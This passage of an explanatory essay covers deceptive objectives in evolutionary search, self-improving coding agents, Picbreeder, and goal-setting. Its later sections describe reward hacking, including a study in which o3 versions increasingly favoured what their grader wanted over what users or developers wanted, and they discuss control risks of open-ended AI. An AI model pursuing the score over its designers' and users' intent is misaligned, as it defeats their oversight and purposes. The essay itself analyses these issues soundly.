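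The method slows search where the score is a good guide. On two easy functions, Weise and colleagues measured a slowdown of roughly 0.05 to 0.45 times the number of possible scores, depending on the algorithm. For OneMax on 100 bits, that would be a slowdown by a factor of about 5 to 45. On another easy function, whose number of possible scores grows with the square of the string length, the slowdown seemed to grow quadratically too. The method therefore suits problems with few possible scores.

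It also needs stepping stones to score differently from other candidates. If all the strings in a large region have the same score, they also have the same count, so the counts don't help the simple version cross that region. Novelty search had a similar difficulty in the maze when its behavior description consisted only of the fitness value.

The advantage also appears on problems that weren't built to be deceptive. On MaxSat, where the task is to satisfy as many logical clauses as possible, every algorithm that used frequencies outperformed all those that used only the score. On a grid of bits in which neighbors should agree, the ordinary algorithms succeeded in every run only up to a size of 6 by 6, while the frequency-based ones did so up to 10 by 10, the largest size tested. Someone who can't tell whether a problem is deceptive can alternate between the two kinds of search, which takes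 at most about twice as long as the faster one alone.

### One landscape, several levels of difficulty

The dependence on the algorithm is especially clear with the DeceptiveLeadingBlocks function, which divides a string into blocks of k bits and awards k points for each all-ones block before the first incomplete one. The first incomplete block earns more points the fewer 1s it has. With k = 4, it earns 3 points for 0000, 2 for a single 1, 1 for two 1s and none for three, but completing it to 1111 earns 4. A search may therefore have to escape a new false peak at each block.

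*A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) analyzes three versions of the (1+1) EA on this function. For a fixed k, the ordinary version needs on the order of n^(k+1) iterations, because it must turn all k zeros into ones in one mutation. The Lamarckian version replaces each new string with the result of a local search that keeps flipping whichever bit improves the score most. Mutation then only has to flip k − 1 zeros, because the local search flips the remaining one, and this version needs on the order of n^k iterations.

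The Baldwinian version needs only about n² iterations, whatever the value of k. It uses the same local search to score a string but leaves the string unchanged. From 0001 or 0011, the local search returns to 0000, so all three strings get the same score and the algorithm can move among them. The false peak has become a plateau, although the objective function is the same in all three versions. Once the algorithm reaches 0111, the local search completes the block and the score rises.

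Local search takes extra evaluations, which can cancel the gain. If each local search step takes n evaluations, the total is on the order of n^(k+1) for the ordinary and Lamarckian versions and n⁴ for the Baldwinian version. The Baldwinian version is slower than the other two for k = 2, equal for k = 3 and faster for k ≥ 4.

Earlier results for k = 2 show an even wider range of running times. Many standard evolutionary algorithms need at most on the order of n³ evaluations, and the Metropolis algorithm, a local search that sometimes accepts a worse string, needs on the order of n². UMDA, which repeatedly estimates a probability for each bit from its best samples, can need time exponential in its sample size, but with better settings it very probably finishes in about n² log n. Benito and colleagues also cite a related method that probably takes only about n log n. Knowing that this landscape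 is deceptive therefore helps little in predicting how long a search will take, unless one also knows the algorithm and its settings.

### Results with simulated robots

Some of the best recent evidence for quality-diversity search comes from Coiffard, Templier and Cully (2025), in *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity*. Their system learns its behavior description from the robot's sensor data, so nobody has to design one. It also regularly deletes about 95% of its stored candidates, which keeps early failures from dominating what it learns. The researchers gave each method 20 runs on two mazes and two locomotion tasks. The table shows the median final scores, where 0 is the best possible score in a maze:

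| Task | Genetic algorithm | Reinforcement learning | MAP-Elites, hand-designed description | New system, learned description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | −12.1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Ant maze | −15.8 | −15.9 | −3.8 | −3.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,722 | 5,037 | 6,713 | 6,951 |
| Walker | 1,345 | 3,275 | 3,809 | 5,115 |

The small maze gives the cleanest comparison, because the genetic algorithm and MAP-Elites used the same kind of mutation there. On the other tasks, both quality-diversity methods also used gradient estimates from reinforcement learning, while the genetic algorithm did not. Reinforcement learning alone still did worse than the new system on all three, even though it trained its gradient estimates far more.

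The choice of behavior description mattered a lot, as it did for novelty search. In the small maze, MAP-Elites needed about 200,000 evaluations when the description was the robot's final position and about 900,000 when it came from laser distance readings. It failed when the description was based on bumper contacts. With the new system, nobody has to choose a description, but the system still uses the objective, because it learns to place robots with similar scores close together.

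In *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, Mertan and Cheney (2025) report a much less favorable case. They studied soft robots of up to nine blocks, where evolution has to find both a body and a controller. They trained a controller for each of the 1,305,840 possible bodies to find out how well that body could perform. They then ran three evolutionary methods 100 times each and counted a result as near-optimal if it fell in the top 30% of the score range.

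MAP-Elites found a near-optimal design in 22 of its runs. A simpler method, which compares candidates by score and age and regularly adds random newcomers, succeeded in 17. These two methods' final scores were statistically indistinguishable. A third method, designed to protect new bodies from early elimination, succeeded in 13. Since the simpler method also maintains diversity, the comparison tests the effect of MAP-Elites' cells, not of diversity in general.

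The main problem was that a new body inherits a controller evolved for a different one, so it scores badly at first and the search discards it before the controller can adapt. In 38 of its runs, MAP-Elites ended on a body that changing a single block would have improved, so it was not even a local optimum. When the researchers scored each body by its estimated potential, even a smaller search consistently found near-optimal bodies.

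The cells gave new bodies limited protection because they were defined only by how many blocks could move and how many could not. There were 28 cells for 1.3 million bodies, or about 47,000 bodies per cell on average. A promising new body often had to compete immediately with a body already in its cell that had a well-adapted controller. MAP-Elites reached local optima among bodies in 62 runs, compared with 22 for the simpler method, but most of these optima were not near-optimal.

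The same study also has some evidence for stepping stones. For two of the five best bodies, controllers trained from scratch on the finished body were unlikely to match the one that had evolved through a series of different bodies. Mertan and Cheney suggest that changing bodies helped the controllers escape false peaks. But they chose the five bodies with the best results across all the experiments and compared each with only ten new training runs, so luck may explain part of the difference.

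### Self-improving coding agents

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of AI agents that rewrite their own code. The system started with one coding agent built on a fixed language model. In each of 80 rounds, it picked an agent from the archive, had it modify its own tools or procedures, and tested the result on programming tasks. It kept every new agent that could still edit code. High-scoring agents with few descendants were most likely to be picked, but any agent in the archive could be.

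The best agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Without the archive it reached only 23%. That version always modified the latest working agent, however, so one bad change could hold back everything after it, even on a landscape with no false peaks. A fairer test of deception is a version that always branches from the best agent so far, which Zhang and colleagues also ran:

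| How the system chose the agent to modify | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent in the archive, favoring high scores and few descendants | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Branching from the best agent closes about 60% of the gap on SWE-bench and two-thirds of it on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The remaining 8 to 10 points are consistent with deception. The final SWE-bench agent also descended from two agents that had scored below their own parents, and a search that always chose the best agent would probably have passed over them. But the Polyglot difference is four tasks out of 50, and the researchers report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%. These results suggest that low-scoring agents can be useful stepping stones, but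 the evidence is much weaker than the comparison with the 23% version makes it look.

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, September 2026) gives a reason for more caution. Agents in its method, which was developed from the Darwin Gödel Machine's released code, receive no benchmark scores during the search. Each agent reads records of earlier attempts at self-modification, edits its own code, and hands over to the edited version. Two lines of agents do this for ten generations and share their records. The average success rate of the two final agents exceeded the original agent's in all six combinations of benchmark and model family.

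Yang and colleagues compared this with two searches that used scores on ten development tasks. Linear search always revised the latest agent, and archive search could return to earlier ones. The table gives success rates on 110 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 60 SWE-bench Multilingual tasks, with both final agents shown for *SelfSearch*:

| Method | GPT, Verified | GPT, Multilingual | DeepSeek, Verified | DeepSeek, Multilingual |
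|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 76.4% | 53.3% | 81.8% | 68.3% |
| Linear search | 77.3% | 60.0% | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Archive search | 76.4% | 56.7% | 86.4% | 70.0% |
| *SelfSearch* | 78.2%, 75.5% | 60.0%, 58.3% | 87.3%, 87.3% | 66.7%, 73.3% |

Linear search beat archive search in three of the four columns, but by only one or two tasks each, and archive search won the fourth by five. An archive wasn't essential here, whereas it was in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The search lasted ten revisions instead of 80, which left less time for an archive to help, and the newer models may also have made fewer damaging changes.

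*SelfSearch* did about as well as the score-guided searches and cost less. It cost $6.52 with the GPT models, compared with $7.53 to $12.35 for the score-guided searches, and $4.03 with DeepSeek, compared with $7.90 to $8.59. It is not a version of novelty search, because it never rewards an agent for being different. One line of agents had written instructions to fix limitations in its abilities, and the other had instructions to get better at changing its approach after failures. The agents could also test their edits as they worked. They therefore still had a goal, but used the language model's judgment instead of a benchmark score to decide what counted as progress.

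## What deceptive objectives imply for setting goals, including goals for AI

Stanley and Lehman (2015), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, extend the argument about search algorithms to science, education and careers. They think that people who measure their progress toward an ambitious goal can get stuck for the same reason as robots that follow a fitness score into a dead end. The argument runs roughly as follows:

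1. Reaching an ambitious goal takes stepping stones that nobody has found yet.
2. These stepping stones rarely resemble the goal.
3. People who pursue the goal directly favor whatever already resembles it.
4. They therefore pass over the stepping stones and are unlikely to get there.

In *Review Essay* (2026), the blogger kingcnut illustrates this with vacuum tubes. Early radio receivers used them to detect signals, and the computer ENIAC later needed over 18,000 of them. Someone who wanted to build a computer in 1900 would have had no obvious reason to work on radio.

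Stanley and Lehman argue against setting goals "whose achievement is anything but certain", but they exempt modest ones. A manufacturer that sets out to become 5% more efficient will often succeed, and so will a company upgrading its software from version 2.0 to 3.0. This exemption is reasonable, but it makes the argument hard to test, because a defender can always say after a success that the goal must have been more modest than it looked.

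The conclusion is also only that resemblance is a bad guide to a goal. It doesn't follow that people who ignore the goal are more likely to reach it, though Stanley goes that far in his slides *The Picbreeder Experiment*: "You can only find things by not looking for them."

### Breeding pictures

The book's main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A small neural network drew each image by computing every pixel's brightness or color from its coordinates and its distance from the center. The site showed a user 15 images at a time. The user picked the most appealing, the site produced mutated offspring, and the cycle repeated until the user published a result. Anyone could then continue breeding from a published image, which the site called branching. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) count over 7,000 published images from more than 140,000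 generations of breeding.

Most random networks produce meaningless blobs, yet users found butterflies, skulls and a car. Stanley found the car while trying to breed more aliens from another user's picture of an alien's face. The eyes moved down and turned into wheels. He says he would never have chosen the alien if he had been looking for a car. But he did start with a goal, and he dropped it when something better turned up.

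Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested what happens when such an image becomes the goal. They took six Picbreeder images and ran the site's own evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, 20 times on each. A score for how closely an image matched the target replaced the human user. Each run had a population of 150 and lasted up to 30,000 generations. The table compares the successful runs with the original discoveries, giving network size as functions plus connections:

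| Target | Successful runs | Average generations | Original generations | Average network size | Original network size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 1 | 19.5 + 23.4 | 6 + 5 |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 12 | 20.3 + 26.4 | 7 + 7 |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 12 | 18 + 24 | 10 + 16 |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | – | 5 | – | 9 + 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | – | 90 | – | 25 + 75 |
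| Skull | 0 of 20 | – | 74 | – | 23 + 57 |

The algorithm and type of network can produce these images, since they have done so before. The matching score also works when the problem is easy enough. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct network structure for the simplest target and left only five weights to evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of similarity would have made things worse, because the ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye and such a measure would penalize them more. This is a good argument if the score has to measure resemblance. A score could instead reward symmetry first and facial features later, which is roughly the order in which they appeared in the skull's ancestry, but nobody would know to do this without having seen that ancestry.

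The comparison between 74 generations and 30,000 is misleading. The 74 generations are only the lineage that happened to end in the skull, out of more than 140,000 generations on the whole site, and nobody had chosen the skull as a target in advance. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that NEAT found it only once, and that a person trying to breed it again from scratch would find this virtually impossible. They suggest judging Picbreeder by its steady supply of interesting images instead. This seems fair, but it changes the question. The experiment is good evidence that resemblance is a poor guide to a chosen image, but it doesn't show that ignoring the image is a better way to reach it. Novelty search did reach a fixed goal in the maze, but the space of behaviors there was small and enclosed by walls.

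### The same picture with different insides

Even the successful runs produced networks much larger than the originals. Woolley and Stanley attribute this to the objective, which rewards small local repairs, so the search builds the image piece by piece. Run length may also matter, since NEAT keeps adding structure, the score doesn't penalize size, and these runs lasted thousands of generations.

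In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, examined the networks' internal structure more closely. They took a network with the same layout as a layered version of the Picbreeder network, but with random starting weights, and trained it to draw the skull. They used gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The network learned to draw an effectively identical skull. Following the pixel error can therefore lead to the skull, so the failure in 2011 depended on the search method as well as the objective.

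The two networks build the image very differently. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two sides don't become symmetric until the output layer, and changing a weight distorts the image. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled, because it stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces and things that should be independent affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

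Picbreeder differs from gradient descent in three ways: it has human users, its networks grow from simple beginnings, and it has no fixed objective. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences. The 2011 runs suggest that the objective matters most, because they produced bloated networks even though they also used NEAT, which grows networks from simple beginnings. The detailed comparison covers only three images.

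The extension to large language models is more speculative. Kumar and colleagues mention that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could do both, perhaps because its representation had become unified or just because its training covered more cases. Kumar and colleagues expect the damage to show mainly at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little training data.

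Newer work suggests that a network's internal organization does affect later learning. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) trained networks on a new pattern in one part of the input range, then on the old pattern again, and checked how much the untouched part deteriorated. With a hand-built network for the function y = |x|, for example, they could change the slope using only positive inputs and see whether the negative side kept its shape. Unified networks forgot substantially less, provided the new pattern fit the existing organization and was not too different from the old one.

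Lehman and Stanley also reduced forgetting in new networks by adding a training loss term that copies the better representation. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes another term, meant to encourage such representations from scratch. That term cut the training steps a transformer needed before it suddenly began to generalize, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Both remedies add to the objective. If they hold up at scale, the damage came from an incomplete objective, and there is less reason to abandon objectives altogether.

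### From pictures to institutions

The score in the image experiment measured only how much a candidate looked like the target. People can also judge whether a step is useful. An engineer can see that testing a fuel pump helps with a moon landing, even though the two don't look alike. The book's argument therefore applies to human plans only where nobody can foresee which steps will be useful, and much of the disagreement is about how common that is.

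The Apollo program is the usual counterexample. Palladium's *The Political Machine Behind the Apollo Program* (2020) argues that a moon landing was impossible when Kennedy announced the goal in 1961, and that the difficulty helped Apollo's leaders win political backing. On this view, people build capable institutions to achieve goals, so setting an ambitious goal can lead them to create the means of reaching it.

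kingcnut replies that NASA could break much of the task down into engineering problems. Jules Verne, who imagined a moon shot from a giant cannon in 1865, could not. The Federation of American Scientists likewise holds that successful moonshots had both a clear goal and a clear path to it. Communications of the ACM calls Apollo the capstone to a series of huge projects that included the Manhattan Project, nuclear submarines and the Atlas and Minuteman missiles.

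The missile engineers were not trying to reach the moon, which supports the book, but they were pursuing objectives, which undermines it. Stepping stones can come from people with fixed goals, as long as those people don't all have the same goal. Picbreeder worked similarly. Woolley and Stanley grant that some users arrived with their own goals, but stress that the site as a whole had none.

For a research funder, this would favor backing many different projects and letting researchers change direction when they find something unexpected, but not funding people who have no aims. Stanley complains in a University of Central Florida article that the demand for accountability has made people afraid to let anyone work without knowing where the work will end up, which is compatible with this milder advice. But the evidence here is historical anecdote, and anecdotes about lucky discoveries leave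 out the aimless projects that led nowhere. Exploring more widely also creates more work, as kingcnut notes, because someone has to sort through the results.

### An ambitious goal reached directly

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge and Claude reached an ambitious goal by aiming at it, which refutes Stanley's slogan if one takes it literally.

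Defenders of the book can answer that the stepping stones were finally in place. Alpöge and Claude could draw on more than 150 years of number theory, on general-purpose language models, and on Lean. People developed most of this for other reasons, and everyone who had tried to settle the hypothesis before had failed.

This answer is plausible, but if every success just shows that the stepping stones were ready, no success could be evidence against the book's theory. To be useful as advice, the theory would have to let us identify beforehand which goals are within reach, and it offers no way to do this. Mathematicians have also developed new mathematics while trying to prove famous conjectures, so pursuing a goal directly can itself produce stepping stones.

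The proof is weaker evidence against the third premise, that people who pursue a goal favor whatever resembles it. A proof checker can confirm that each step is valid, but it can't measure how far an unfinished proof is from the end, so somebody has to judge which approach is promising. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. So people can use a goal to choose what to work on without also using it to score each step, and deception is a problem with the scoring.

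The result is also some evidence against the worry that fractured representations severely limit language models at the frontiers of knowledge. Claude may still have such representations, but if so, they did not prevent this result.

### When the objective itself is wrong

Deception is one of two ways an objective can fail, and the other is misspecification. A deceptive objective may correctly rank the best solution highest, as the fitness function in the maze did, but the search doesn't reach that solution. When an objective is misspecified, the search succeeds but produces a result the designer doesn't want. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt. It might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever, which is a case of reward hacking.

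A more powerful search helps with deception but makes misspecification worse. A weak search may never reach the higher score that comes from puncturing the bag, perhaps because the first attempts lower the score. Methods that get past false peaks will also get past those that kept a weaker search from reaching an exploit.

Designers often reward intermediate steps because the final goal gives too little guidance. This is the usual remedy for deception, but it also creates new opportunities for reward hacking, since a learner may pursue the intermediate rewards instead of the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a simulated bicycle that earned reward for moving toward its destination and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

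They showed how to add guidance without this problem. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), an estimate of how promising it is. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. Suppose γ is 0.9, the start has potential 0, and a point nearer the destination has potential 1. Riding to that point earns 0.9. Riding back earns −1, which counts as −0.9 because it comes one step later. The lap is worth nothing.

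The same cancellation happens on any route. The potential of each state along the way is added once and subtracted once, so over a long run only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every policy gains or loses the same amount from a given start, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other extra reward that depends only on the move can change the best policy in some environment.

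This guarantee has two limits. First, it doesn't ensure that a learner will find the best policy. If the potential in the hard maze were minus the straight-line distance to the goal, with γ = 1 the extra rewards up to any point would add up to how much closer the learner had come to the goal, which is the same signal that misled the fitness-based search. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the problem. Second, the method preserves the original objective along with its flaws, so if puncturing the bag was the best policy before the extra rewards were added, it remains the best policy afterward.

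Language models may learn to pursue the score itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. One run of one model can't show how general this is, but a model with this tendency would probably treat each added reward as another target, whatever the designer meant it to encourage.

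### Safety without a fixed objective

Dropping the objective removes the particular score a system could exploit, but the designer still wants some results and not others. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three layers in open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new things. The ideal objective is what the designer hopes for, including that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are the pressures the designer builds into the search. If the search produces agents that can learn, the agent incentives are what those agents pursue.

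In biological evolution, the explicit incentive differs from both the goals of the agents it produces and the result a designer might have wanted. The incentive is survival and reproduction, but humans pursue things that used to promote reproduction, such as food and sex, and they use birth control. Someone who had started evolution hoping to produce intelligence would have succeeded, but only through an incentive defined without reference to intelligence.

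Ecoffet and colleagues argue that open-ended search is harder to control because its incentives are only indirectly linked to its goals. In ordinary training, the explicit incentive nearly always translates the goal directly, such as accuracy for a classifier. In open-ended search, it is a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something good, and small changes to the starting conditions may have large effects much later. They also see a benefit in agents departing from their incentives, since humans could develop justice and art partly because they don't devote themselves to reproduction, which evolution rewards. This offers little comfort, because agents could also depart from their incentives in ways that nobody wants.

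Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, expected the necessary safety work to look much like the work for AI built with ordinary reinforcement learning. He thought the problems were the same and differed only in difficulty. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, see the risks as unique. They define an open-ended system as one whose products are novel and learnable. Products are novel if an observer who stops learning will always find some later product harder to predict than the current ones. They conclude that nobody can reliably foresee whether future products will be safe.

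That conclusion doesn't follow from the definition alone. An observer who can't predict a program's next output may still know that the program has no internet access. Sheth and colleagues argue more convincingly that an open-ended system's goals may change as it runs, so a safety test can go out of date. They also warn that components that are safe separately can be harmful in combination.

*Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, says that the challenges of open-ended agents "differ qualitatively" from those of static or task-bounded models. It names loss of predictability, emergent misalignment and the difficulty of keeping control as systems evolve. These problems seem closer to Shah's description. A system with a fixed objective can also learn unintended goals and behave unpredictably in new situations,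 and if it keeps learning after release, its safety tests may stop being valid. Open-ended search makes all of this more likely and harder to check, and the designer has no written objective, even a flawed one, to compare the results with.
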